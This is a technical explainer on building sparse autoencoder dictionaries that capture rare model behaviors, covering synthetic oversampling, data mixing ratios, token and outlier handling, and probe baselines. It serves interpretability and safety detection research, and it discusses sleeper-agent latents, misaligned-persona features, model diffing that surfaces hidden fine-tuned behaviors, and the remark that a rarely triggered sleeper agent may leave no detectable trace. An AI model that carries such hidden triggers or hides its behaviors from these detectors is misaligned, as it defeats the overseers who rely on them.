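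Importance sampling changes how often training uses each example and leaves the loss unchanged. Drawing an example ten times as often has the same average effect on the gradient as multiplying its loss by ten, but spreads that effect over ten smaller updates. Neither method adds new examples. In the earlier illustration, a concept appeared 40 times in 400 million tokens of ordinary text, possibly in a handful of documents. Weighting those tokens 100 times more heavily would make the concept count as if it appeared 4,000 times, but the dictionary would still train on only 40 contexts and could learn their wording instead of the concept. Retrieval adds new contexts, so it makes sense to search first and to weight or repeat examples only if the search finds too few.

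## Synthetic examples and oversampling

When a corpus contains too few examples of a behavior, a researcher can have a language model write more. Giving these examples a larger share of the training data than they have in ordinary text is a form of oversampling. Synthetic examples are quick to produce, but the generator wrote them, so the model under study only processes examples of the behavior and may never show it.

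### Anthropic's bioweapons experiment

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers added synthetic text about bioweapons to a dictionary's training data because even the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to the subject. They thought that covering every concept in a layer might take more computation than current pretraining runs use.

Before the change, the latents that best predicted that a biology prompt was harmful were general ones for making dangerous or illegal things. Afterward, the latent for modifying pathogens was the most predictive, and another important one responded to text about how viruses spread.

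The team presented the result as preliminary and did not report the share of synthetic text, the size of the new dictionary, the number of new latents or any score on ordinary text. They did not describe a control dictionary trained with the same settings but without the added text. Some of the difference could therefore come from the random seed, although chance is unlikely to explain why the new latents match the subject of the added text so closely.

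### Tests with classifiers

Bricken and colleagues then tested whether such latents help detect harmful requests. They trained classifiers on harmful and harmless synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one labeled "human". Oversampling synthetic biology text in the dictionary's training mix improved the latent classifier on every test set except the human one.

That exception matters to anyone who wants to detect real requests. The new latents may capture how a language model writes about bioweapons, which may differ from how people do. Alternatively, the classifier, which was also trained on synthetic prompts, may have given weight to latents that do not carry over to human writing. Retraining only the classifier on some human prompts would help separate these explanations. If the oversampled dictionary then did better than the ordinary one, its latents were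 adequate and the problem was in the classifier.

The group converted one synthetic set of prompts into unfamiliar formats, using languages such as Korean and Hebrew and encodings such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. On these prompts, with a dictionary trained on a 90% biology mix, the latent classifier reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier on raw activations. The gap was smaller on the original prompts.

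This comparison is between two kinds of classifier input, so it does not measure the benefit of oversampling. Measuring that would require testing the same translated prompts with a dictionary trained on an ordinary data mix. The translated prompts also began as synthetic text, and patterns from the generator, such as requests for a certain word count, can survive translation.

### Artifacts of synthetic text

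One such habit was adding academic formatting instructions, which the classifiers associated with harmless prompts. Bricken and colleagues found this habit by reading the examples that most activated the classifier's important latents. The latent for these instructions was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. When the researchers switched off the latent and retrained the classifier, scores fell on most of the synthetic sets but did not change on the human one. Some of the classifier's success on synthetic prompts therefore came from the way the generator wrote harmless requests.

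Holding back part of the synthetic data for testing does not reveal this problem, because the held-back prompts contain the same patterns. A test set written by people or by a different generator is more informative.

The generator's habits also take up latents that could represent the behavior. Suppose synthetic prompts average 100 tokens, one in eight contains formatting instructions, and one in 200 mentions a particular hazard. If synthetic prompts make up 10% of the training mix, formatting instructions appear about once in 8,000 tokens and the hazard once in 200,000. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, a dictionary with 8,000 live latents has an even chance of learning the formatting instructions, but it needs 200,000 live latents for the same chance of learning the hazard.

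In another example, from the sleeper-agent experiments, Bricken and colleagues ran a control with a model that had never learned the behavior. The latent for the word "HATE" was also active on "my" in a poem and on a hyphen in an unrelated list.

Several precautions reduce these artifacts:

- Have the same generator write harmless examples with the same length, format and tone.
- Use more than one generator and many different instructions, and remove phrases that recur across examples.
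- Look for the latent's strongest examples in text that contains no synthetic material.
- Strengthen or weaken the latent to check that it affects the model's behavior.

The first precaution has a cost. If half of the synthetic text is harmless, a 10% share contains only 5% harmful text.

### Published mixing ratios

In published work, special text makes up anywhere from 0.5% to 100% of the training mix. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes dictionaries for chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on about 70% Pile text, 30% LMSYS conversations, and 0.5% insecure code and bad medical advice, which are known to cause emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on them. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a dictionary trained on 73 million activations, 1.8 million of which (about 2.5%) came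 from collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and toxic text.

Crosscoder projects also mix several kinds of text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from LMSYS conversations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) used about 200 million tokens to compare models before and after fine-tuning. About a tenth came from general prompts and the two models' responses, and the rest came from web text, LMSYS conversations and, by default, the fine-tuning data.

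| Dictionary or crosscoder | Special text | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* | Insecure code, bad medical advice | 0.5% |
| Sleeper agents, Bricken and colleagues | Sleeper-agent text | 1% |
| Phi-3 Mini refusal dictionary | Toxic statements about groups | 1.45% |
| *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* | Safety-related prompts | 2.5% |
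| Kassem and colleagues | Both models' responses to general prompts | 10% |
| Bioweapons classifiers, Bricken and colleagues | Biology text | 90% |
| *Resurrecting the Salmon* | Medical questions and answers | 100% |

The smaller shares are probably enough only for broad concepts. The misaligned-persona dictionaries have 131,072 latents. If all are live, a concept found only in the special text must appear on about one in 650 of that text's tokens to have an even chance of getting a latent. For the safety-related prompts, which had a 2.5% share and a dictionary with about 25,000 live latents, the threshold is about one in 600. General toxicity could easily be that common, but a particular kind of request probably is not.

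The persona study also tested whether the misaligned text was necessary. The researchers trained four dictionaries on layer 11 of Llama, one each on the full mix, the mix without misaligned text, chat alone, and pretraining text alone. They then fine-tuned Llama on bad medical advice and computed the average change in its activations just before a reply. From each dictionary, they took the 200 latents with directions most similar to this change, strengthened each one, and measured how far it moved the model's answers to 32 two-choice questions toward the misaligned option.

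The dictionary trained on pretraining text yielded substantially fewer relevant latents than the three trained with chat data. The chat-trained dictionaries without misaligned examples also did well, so adding 0.5% misaligned examples seems to have been unnecessary here. The chat data probably supplied enough examples already, since LMSYS conversations include jailbreaks that ask the model to play an evil or "opposite" character, and several of the latents the researchers found responded to such prompts.

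The researchers expressed low confidence in this comparison and trained only one dictionary per mix. The result also concerns personas, which are common in chat logs, so it is weaker evidence about specialized subjects such as bioweapons.

### Choosing the share

A share can be estimated before training and then adjusted:

1. Choose a target number of occurrences. By the Sonnet rule, a concept has an even chance of getting a latent if it occurs about as many times as the number of training tokens divided by the number of live latents. For 400 million tokens and 100,000 live latents, that is 4,000 occurrences.
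2. Convert the target to tokens. If the concept appears on one in 5,000 synthetic tokens, 4,000 occurrences require 20 million synthetic tokens, or 5% of the mix.
3. Estimate how much coverage of ordinary text this share would cost.
4. Train dictionaries with several shares around the estimate and compare them.

The frequency in the second step should be that of the rarest concept that needs its own latent. For example, a set might consist of 250-token examples that each contain one harmful request, split equally among 20 kinds. The end of a harmful request then appears on one token in 250, but the end of one particular kind appears on one in 5,000. If a single latent for all harmful requests is enough, the set needs to make up only 0.25% of the mix.

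The table shows the trade-off for one kind of request in the same run. The last column gives the frequency at which a concept found only in ordinary text has a 50% chance of getting a latent.

| Synthetic share | Synthetic tokens | 250-token examples | Occurrences of the rare concept | Live latents needed for the rare concept | Frequency needed in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 million | 16,000 | 800 | 500,000 | 1 in 99,000 |
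| 10% | 40 million | 160,000 | 8,000 | 50,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 90% | 360 million | 1.44 million | 72,000 | about 5,600 | 1 in 10,000 |

With 100,000 live latents, a 1% share of synthetic text is too small for this concept. A 10% share is twice what the rule requires and barely affects coverage of ordinary text. At 90%, a concept in ordinary text must be about ten times as common to get a latent as it would without the synthetic text. If concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, the dictionary would cover only about a tenth as many ordinary concepts. Many of its latents would probably go to finer divisions of the synthetic text and to patterns specific to the generator.

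A 90% share can still make sense for a dictionary that only has to distinguish harmful from harmless biology prompts, but it is a poor choice for studying how a refusal relates to the model's other representations or for comparing harmful requests with ordinary conversations.

### How many different examples

The table assumes that every example is different. Generating 360 million tokens would take about 10 hours at the earlier speed of 10,000 tokens per second, but the generator may start repeating itself long before then. A researcher with only 16,000 examples could reach a 90% share by using each one 90 times.

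In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the total number of training tokens fixed and varying how many of the activations were distinct. With 1.28 billion training tokens, reconstruction leveled off at about 20 million distinct activations for 16,000 latents and 160 million for 128,000, or roughly 1,250 per latent. Beyond that point, repeating stored activations was nearly as good as generating new ones.

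They described the value of repetition with an effective number of activations:

$$N_{eff} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

Here $U$ is the number of different activations and $R$ is how often each is repeated after its first use. In the simpler of the two fits, the constant $R^*$ is 13.7. Using every activation 20 times then has about the same effect as using 11 times as many different activations once each, and further repetition can raise that multiple to at most about 15. The other fit, in which $R^*$ falls as the dictionary gets wider, matched the data better, so wide dictionaries benefit less from repetition.

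By the simpler fit, using 16,000 examples 90 times each would be worth about as much as 235,000 different examples, far fewer than the 1.44 million in the table. This is a rough extrapolation, because Koriagin and colleagues measured reconstruction of whole text collections, not rare concepts.

Repeating examples also cannot add a concept that is missing from them. If each example independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a subtype of the behavior, the chance that 1,000 examples all lack it is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. With 5,000 examples, it is 0.7%. Examples from one generator are rarely independent, so the real risk is probably higher.

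Training on a narrow subject did not clearly reduce the number of different activations needed. For dictionaries with 32,000 latents and 640 million training tokens, reconstruction stopped improving much beyond 40 million different activations for web text, 40 million for Python code and 80 million for mathematical text. The web text and code figures work out to 1,250 activations per latent, and at that ratio a dictionary with a million latents would need over a billion. The widest medical dictionary in *Resurrecting the Salmon* had about a million latents but only about 50 million training tokens, which suggests that many of its latents had too little data.

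A practical approach is to store and reuse the ordinary text and use the effort saved to generate more varied synthetic examples. In the 1.28-billion-token runs, reusing activations cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64, depending on the number of latents, with little loss of reconstruction quality.

### Running the sweep

A sweep for the example above could use shares of 0%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, with three random seeds for each. For every dictionary, the researcher would record how well the best single latent detects the behavior in examples that people wrote or that the model produced naturally. The researcher would also record the variance explained on ordinary text and the number of latents active only on synthetic text. Detection should improve as the share increases and then level off, while the variance explained on ordinary text should eventually fall.

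The best choice is usually the smallest share with a detection score close to the highest one. Researchers should decide how large a gap to accept before looking at the results, because the choice of share depends on it. In the Python experiments by Koriagin and colleagues, tightening the allowed loss of explained variance from 0.01 to 0.005 doubled the number of different activations required, and tightening it to 0.0025 doubled the number again.

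Short pilot runs can reduce the compute needed for the sweep if researchers compare shares by detection score, not by whether a specific latent appears. Ghosh and colleagues found that classifiers based on a single latent were about as accurate after 5 million activations as after 500 million. But many individual latents from such short runs do not reappear in longer ones. The researchers tested standard benchmark concepts, so the finding may not hold for a behavior with only a few dozen occurrences in a pilot run.

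Fine-tuning a copy of the same general dictionary on each mix also saves computation. The researcher can compare each latent with its original version to see which ones the synthetic text changed. However, fine-tuning on a narrow subject can sharply reduce accuracy on ordinary text, as the boosting experiments showed, so each mix still needs general text.

### The circularity objection

Researchers can only write examples of a behavior they already suspect exists. Oversampling therefore cannot reveal behaviors nobody has thought of, and finding those is one of the main things people hope to do with dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues list a version of this problem among the limitations of their sleeper-agent method, which needs the data that made the model misbehave. An auditor who receives a suspicious model usually does not have that data.

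The objection matters little to a researcher who wants a latent for refusals, since it is well known that chat models refuse requests. That researcher has to decide instead whether labeled synthetic examples are better used to train a probe directly. The objection is serious for unknown behaviors, but there are several partial replies.

One option is to oversample broad categories, such as deception, manipulation and dangerous knowledge, without guessing the exact behavior. The persona study supports this, because a dictionary trained on ordinary chat logs, without any of the special examples, had latents related to misalignment. But the more categories there are, the less text each one gets. If 20 categories share 10% of a 400-million-token run, each has 2 million tokens. With 100,000 live latents, a concept must appear on about one in 500 of its category's tokens to get a latent, so only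 the main themes of each category are likely to get one.

Another option is automated red-teaming, in which one language model writes many prompts meant to make the model under study misbehave and another judges the responses. This can produce requests, and ways of disguising them, that the researchers would not have written, and the responses show the studied model's own behavior. But the judge needs a description of misbehavior, so the search mostly finds new forms of the kinds of harm already described.

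Selecting for diversity requires no such description. Ghosh and colleagues tested farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. Keeping 1% of the activations this way could make a rare concept at most 100 times more common, such as one token in 100,000 instead of one in 10 million. In 79% of their comparisons, latents trained on these samples were easier for a language model to describe and predict than latents trained on random samples. Random sampling gave better reconstruction and did better in several tests that intervened on latents to change the model's behavior. The diverse samples also contained more activations of extreme size, so some of the added variety may be uninteresting. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure whether rare concepts were more likely to get latents.

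The same idea can guide the generation of synthetic text. A researcher can ask for examples that differ from the existing ones in topic, format and tone, measure how far their activations are from those of the existing examples, and generate more in regions with few examples. This should help find missing variants of a known behavior, but a generator is unlikely to produce a behavior that neither its training nor its instructions cover.

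If two versions of a model exist, comparing them can replace guessing. Kassem and colleagues studied ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have odd behaviors, such as believing false facts or hiding a secret word. They sampled 200,000 general prompts and had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half. They then ran every prompt and response through both models. Their crosscoder reserved 80% of its latents for differences between the models and had an extra loss term that trained these latents to predict the difference in activations:

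$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \|(\mathbf{x}_{ft} - \mathbf{x}_{base}) - (\mathbf{W}_{ft} - \mathbf{W}_{base})\,\mathbf{z}_\Delta\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_{ft}$ and $\mathbf{x}_{base}$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models, the $\mathbf{W}$ matrices are their decoders, and $\mathbf{z}_\Delta$ contains the strengths of the reserved latents. The method found latents that could produce or suppress the odd behaviors. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving the fine-tuning data out of the training mix did not qualitatively change the results.

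This is the best evidence here that a dictionary can find a narrow behavior without examples of it. The method requires an earlier version of the model, and it works only if the fine-tuning leaves some trace in responses to general prompts. A sleeper agent with a rare trigger might show no such trace.

A researcher can instead train only on normal text. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes dictionaries of 16,384 latents for anomaly detection, trained on about 206,000 activations per model, all from safe text. This method requires no examples of the harm, but someone must judge which text is safe. With only about 13 activations per latent, most individual latents are unlikely to be reliable. An anomaly score can at most pick out unusual inputs, which someone must read to find out what the behavior is. Those inputs can then serve as the first examples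 for retrieval or oversampling.

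## Which tokens, context lengths and outliers to keep

Two researchers who run the same text through the same model can still train different dictionaries if they format the text differently, keep different tokens, cut passages at different lengths or treat extreme activations differently. Each choice takes a few lines of code, and a bad one can remove most of the rare examples the researcher collected.

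### Chat tags and wrapped web pages

Bricken and colleagues found that the texts used to train the model, train the dictionary and test the dictionary must either all use chat markers or all leave them out. Adding the markers to the test prompts improved their classifiers on latents. Consistent markers also mattered for classifiers on raw activations, so part of the problem lies in the model's activations, and a better dictionary would not solve that part.

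Format seems to affect latents more than wording does. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* altered 1,000 prompts in six ways and compared the latents of 27 public dictionaries at the same token in each version. In all 27, irrelevant context and format wrappers shifted the latents more than small edits to punctuation and wording did. The shifts were also systematic. On new alterations of the same kind, the affected latents moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for latents drawn at random from the same candidates.

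The templates have to match in full, including line breaks and the markers that open the reply. If a test script leaves out the reply markers, the prompt's last token is the user's final word or full stop. A refusal direction computed at that token may differ from one computed just before the reply.

Web pages have no conversational turns, so researchers who use them with a chat model wrap each page in the markers for a user message and add the markers that open a reply. When Lieberum and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 9B, they trained on every token except the user's opening markers, which are identical in every document and have much larger activations than other tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, each reply marker makes up about 0.1% of tokens, which is common enough for the SAE to learn several latents for it. But these markers follow a web page and no reply comes after them,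 so wrapped pages contain few requests that the model is about to refuse and no refusals by the model.

### The tokens between request and reply

Refusal latents tend to activate most strongly on the chat markers at the end of a request, both in the dictionary trained on LMSYS conversations and in the base-model dictionaries that Yeo and colleagues applied to chat models. A likely reason is that a language model computes each activation only from the current token and earlier ones. At "how do I make a", the activation cannot depend on whether the next word is "cake" or "bomb". The chat markers come after the whole request and have little content of their own to represent. The model also predicts the first word of its reply at the last marker, so any information that makes that word "Sorry" must have reached that token by the final layers.

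End-of-turn markers are easy to drop by accident. Researchers commonly leave out padding, start-of-text and end-of-text tokens. Many tokenizers list end-of-turn markers in the same group of special tokens, so a script that masks the whole group removes them too. The dictionary can still learn latents for harmful topics from the words of the request, but it gets no examples from the tokens where refusal latents are strongest. Printing the kept tokens of a few conversations is enough to catch this mistake.

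Even when a script keeps the reply markers, a given marker rarely follows a harmful request. In the earlier illustration, where conversations average 500 tokens and one in 50 contains a harmful request, this happens once in 25,000 tokens. The choice of tokens can raise this frequency without any new text. If the script keeps 50 random tokens from each conversation, it keeps a given marker in one conversation out of ten, and the frequency stays at one in 25,000. If it always keeps five reply markers and picks the other 45 tokens at random, the frequency rises to one in 2,500. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, a dictionary then needs 2,500 live latents, instead of 25,000, for an even chance of having a latent for these tokens.

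Keeping a fixed number of tokens from each conversation raises the five markers' share of the training tokens from 1% to 10%. Most of these markers follow harmless requests, so the dictionary will probably use more latents for common kinds of request. This method also favors short conversations. A 50-token exchange contributes all of its tokens, while a 5,000-token exchange contributes 1%.

Another approach is to average the activations over each turn. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) notes that the number of active latents in a transcript grows in proportion to its length, which makes long transcripts hard to study. Averaging avoids this but dilutes anything that happens on a single token. A concept with strength 10 on one token of a 500-token turn adds only 0.02 to the average, so averaging is a poor choice for latents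 that are active only on the reply markers.

### Shuffling, and training on replies

Lieberum and colleagues used a shuffling bucket of a million activations, which holds about 1,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. After shuffling, a batch of 4,096 contains about four tokens from each passage, rather than every token from four passages.

Shuffling makes a large difference for rare behaviors. If one passage contains 100 tokens of a refusal, an unshuffled run uses them all in one or two updates. Shuffling spreads them over about 80 of the bucket's 244 updates, so the latent gets many small corrections from batches that also contain ordinary text.

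Whether to train on replies as well as prompts depends on the behavior. A latent for an upcoming refusal can be learned from just the request and the reply markers, and a dictionary trained only on users' instructions did well in the 2024 refusal experiment. But a latent for giving way halfway through an answer can only be learned from the answer. If the model has just written the replies, their activations can be collected with one more pass over the finished conversations, and they will match the activations from when the model wrote them, apart from rounding.

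Replies are usually longer than requests, so including them makes the markers rarer. If a conversation has 100 tokens up to the start of the reply and 400 in the reply, including the whole reply makes each marker one-fifth as frequent. Setting a separate quota for each part of the conversation avoids this.

### Dictionaries applied to longer text

In 2024, researchers took dictionaries for GPT-2 Small trained on 128-token passages from OpenWebText and tested them on 1,024-token passages from the same collection. They ran 100,000 tokens through the model and measured L0, squared error and added loss at each position. All three looked normal up to about token 128 and then rose sharply, most of all in the early layers. In the deepest layer, the dictionary remained usable up to about token 200. The activations were almost the same size at late positions as at early ones, so extreme values do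 not explain the failure.

Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, found a likely cause. The activation before GPT-2's first layer is exactly the sum of a token vector and a learned position vector, so they could compute the latents for every combination of token and position. About 50 of the dictionary's 24,576 latents tracked position, each covering a range of neighboring positions below 128.

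Beyond 128 tokens, the dictionary received position vectors that had never occurred in training. Latents for early positions became active at late ones, and latents for specific tokens became active on the wrong tokens. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" was active on the word fragment "leep" late in a passage. The reconstruction error was much larger than that of a random vector of similar size. Chughtai and Lau suggest that a little fine-tuning on longer passages might repair the dictionary, but they did not try it.

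This failure may be specific to older models. Many newer ones use rotary embeddings, which rotate vectors inside attention according to position instead of adding a position vector to the residual stream. Chughtai and Lau note that dictionaries for Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings, do not seem to have this problem.

A later test on Llama 3.1 8B, which also uses them, supports this. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries on the first 1,024 tokens of each document and tested them on 166 documents cut at 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 was 55, up from 50. The decline in quality had leveled off by then. The long documents came from a benchmark collection, so part of the 12% may be due to the different text.

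Such averages can still fail to show that the SAE has no latent for something that occurs only late in a conversation. It lacks one because the truncated training text contains no examples.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related test on Pythia 160M, using dictionaries that learn how strongly each latent persists from one token to the next. The researchers trained them on passages of 32 to 512 tokens. As the passages got longer, median persistence rose only from 0.122 to 0.151, and they settled on 256 tokens. The 95th percentile rose more, from 0.394 to 0.502. Training on short passages may therefore make some slow concepts seem briefer than they are. The test did not measure how well the dictionaries reconstruct text longer than their training passages.

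### Choosing a passage length

Published context lengths vary by a factor of more than 100. The table shows how many full-length passages fit into a shuffling buffer of a million activations if a researcher keeps every token.

| Passage length | Used for | Passages per million activations |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | OpenAI's dictionaries (Gao and colleagues) | 15,600 |
| 128 tokens | The GPT-2 Small dictionaries in the 2024 length test | 7,800 |
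| 256 tokens | *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,900 |
| 1,024 tokens | *Llama Scope*, the medical dictionaries | 980 |
| Up to 8,192 tokens | Separate conversations in Li and colleagues' sequential training | at least 120 |

For a given number of activations, short passages provide more variety, but their tokens are not typical of those in longer text. In Lieberum and colleagues' dictionaries for the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the reconstruction error rose quickly from near zero over the first few tokens, then kept rising more slowly. A dictionary trained on 64-token passages, or on harmful prompts of 25 tokens, learns mostly from early positions that are easy to reconstruct.

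A researcher who needs late tokens should run the whole conversation through the model, because cutting off the earlier turns would change the activations. Keeping only 100 tokens from each 8,192-token conversation restores the variety, since the buffer then holds tokens from 10,000 conversations. But the model has to process about 80 tokens for each activation kept. This is practical for a small special corpus, while ordinary text can stay at 1,024 tokens or fewer.

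### Latents that track position

Latents for position also appear in deeper layers. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, into several classes. One class tracks position, such as the distance from the start of a text, paragraph or sentence. When the researchers removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations and trained new dictionaries, few new dense latents appeared. They conclude that dense latents reflect something in the model and are not just a flaw of training.

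*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) reports another effect of position in GPT-2 Small. Averaged over all latents, activation strength rose and fell about twice over 1,024 positions, and four times in layers 1 to 3. Setting the position vectors to zero or shuffling them removed the pattern. The author suggests that a separate group of position latents emerges in the early layers, but calls this explanation speculative. The dictionaries were trained on passages of only 128 tokens, so some of the pattern at later positions could come from their failure on longer text.

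Datasets collected for a rare behavior often place it at the same point in every text. If all the harmful requests in a training mix are single prompts of about 25 tokens, they all end near the start of the text. The dictionary could then learn one latent for a harmful request at an early position, and that latent would activate more weakly when the same request comes in the fifth turn of a conversation. Placing some of the requests after harmless turns keeps harmful requests from always appearing early. Comparing a latent's activation on the same request in the first and fifth turns would show whether this helped.

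### How one outlier dominates the squared error

Activations many times larger than the rest occur mostly on start tokens, line breaks and opening chat markers. Delisle and Tan link the largest values to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the model's attention regardless of the text's content. Early layers produce the extreme values that make these tokens attract attention.

The loss squares the reconstruction error, so activations with large norms have a disproportionate effect. Suppose a batch has 4,095 activations of norm 1 and one of norm 100. If an untrained dictionary misses the same proportion of each, the outlier's squared error is $100^2 = 10{,}000$ times that of an ordinary token and makes up $10{,}000 / 14{,}095$, or 71%, of the batch's total. A refusal token of norm 1 contributes 1/14,095 of the total, compared with 1/4,096 if every activation had norm 1.

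Clipping the gradient does not reduce an outlier's share of the update, because it shrinks the contributions of all tokens in the batch by the same factor. Anthropic's January 2025 training recipe, for example, clips the gradient's norm to 1.

A dictionary soon learns to reconstruct the dominant direction that outliers create. A TopK dictionary can do this equally well with one latent that matches the direction or with various sets of latents that each match it partly, as long as the rest of their directions cancel out. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, each random seed gave a different set of these partial latents, with 38 to 106 per dictionary, or about 1% of the live latents.

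This small group can mislead someone searching for a rare behavior. Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's error rises when they switch each one off. Switching off a partial latent breaks the cancellation, so the error rises sharply and the latent ranks near the top. In five models with a very dominant direction, 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents on average had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The latents ranked most important in such a dictionary mostly help reconstruct the outliers.

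### Dropping, capping and rescaling

The remedies differ in how much weight they leave to an activation 100 times the usual length.

| Remedy | Squared length compared with an ordinary token | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the token | 0 | Loses anything else the token represents |
| Cap the length at 10 times the usual one | 100 | The cap is arbitrary |
| Divide all activations by one constant | 10,000 | Leaves the outlier's relative weight unchanged |
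| Scale every activation to the same length | 1 | Loses differences in length |
| Remove the dominant direction | That of what remains | Loses any part of the behavior along that direction |

Dropping the start token is the safest choice. Later tokens cannot influence it, so its activation is the same in every passage and contains no information about a behavior. The same is true of the user's opening markers if every conversation begins with them. But outliers can also occur later in a text, which is why dropping the first token worked for Llama 3.1 8B but hardly helped for Qwen 2.5 7B.

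Dividing every activation vector by the same constant lets one sparsity penalty λ work across layers or models, but the outlier stays 100 times longer than its neighbors. Lieberum and colleagues chose the constant so that the average squared length was 1, while He and colleagues and Anthropic set the average length to the square root of the number of entries in the vector.

Rescaling can even do harm if the researcher computes the constant before removing outliers. In the example, the average squared length is $14{,}095 / 4{,}096$, or 3.44, so rescaling divides every squared length by 3.44. Suppose λ is 0.3 and a concept leaves an unexplained part with $r^2 = 0.5$ on ordinary tokens. Before rescaling, a latent for that concept lowers the loss. After rescaling, $r^2$ is 0.15, and the latent would raise the loss however common the concept is. The constant should therefore come from the tokens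 that remain once the outliers are removed.

Gao and colleagues instead subtracted each activation's average entry from all its entries, then scaled the activation to length 1, so an outlier counts as much as any other token. This makes a latent's strength relative to the activation's length before scaling, which makes strengths harder to compare across tokens. For example, a concept that adds a vector of length 1 contributes 0.1 after scaling if the activation had length 10, but 0.05 if it had length 20.

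Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations, trained the dictionary on the rest, and added the direction back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. With the same number of active latents, the error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B but by less than 5% in the other models tested. Adding an L1 penalty to a TopK dictionary also raised the share of reappearing latents, from 6.4% to 94.9% on GPT-2, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error.

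Another way to keep outliers out of the main dictionary, without discarding them, is to train a separate dictionary on them. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) trained one dictionary on only the high-norm tokens of DINOv2 and another on all its tokens. Nearly all latents stayed live in both, but the outlier dictionary's reconstructions were less well aligned with the original activations (cosine similarity of about 0.63). DINOv2 is an image model, so this is weak evidence about language models.

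### Checking what a filter removes

Filtering activations by norm can remove different content from different texts, including the behavior itself, whereas filtering tokens by position removes the same positions from every passage. Unusual inputs, such as encoded requests or long strings of symbols, may have unusually large activations, and so may the chat markers where refusal latents are strongest. Aggressive filtering is most tempting with a tilted loss, which gives extra weight to badly reconstructed examples.

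Reading a sample of the tokens a filter removed is unlikely to reveal that it removed a rare behavior. Suppose the filter drops the 1% of activations with the largest norms, and the behavior occupies one token in 100,000. Even if the filter removes every one of those tokens, they make up only one in 1,000 of the removed tokens. Someone who reads 100 removed tokens has about a 90% chance of seeing no example of the behavior.

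Researchers should test the filter on known examples of the rare behavior and compare the removal rate with that for ordinary tokens. If the filter drops 1% of ordinary tokens but 20% of the tokens at the end of known harmful requests, they should exempt those positions or cap the length of their activation vectors.

Removing the dominant direction prevents the dictionary from learning the part of the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$ that lies along it, so the cosine similarity between the two directions should be checked first. At a similarity of 0.3, that part is 9% of the squared length of $\mathbf{r}$, which is probably an acceptable loss. At 0.8, it is 64%, and another remedy would be better.

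## Comparing a specialized dictionary with simpler detectors

Someone who has labeled examples of a behavior may not need a dictionary to detect it. Training a linear probe on 1,024 prompts of 100 tokens takes one pass through the model over about 100,000 tokens and a quick regression. A 400-million-token dictionary run puts about 4,000 times as much text through the model before any training starts. An even simpler detector uses a difference of averages, computed like the refusal direction. A new activation gets the score

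$$s(\mathbf{x}) = (\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{with} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{without})\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

and the detector flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. In the online discussion of Google DeepMind's results that Marks took part in, another researcher reported that this difference worked well both for classifying text and for steering a model. Probe directions were good only for classifying. A specialized dictionary is worth its cost only if it does something these methods cannot, or does it better.

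### Probes on 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a tweet is happy. They trained five kinds of probes, from logistic regression to small neural networks, on Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 activations at the last token of each text. For comparison, they used *Gemma Scope* dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those.

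The researchers compared so many methods and settings that some dictionary would beat the probes on the test examples by luck. They therefore chose the method for each task as a practitioner would, by its AUC on separate validation examples, and only then measured its test score. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, they chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than when they chose only among the other methods.

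Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to do better with poor data, because using a few meaningful inputs makes overfitting less likely. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. In another test, they mislabeled up to half of the examples. Latents did not meaningfully improve average results in any of these conditions. The tests with few examples and unbalanced classes matter most for rare behaviors, since a researcher may have only 20 examples of the behavior.

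Latents also tended to do worse than logistic regression on text that differed from the training examples. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase. More French text in the dictionary's training data might have produced a broader latent.

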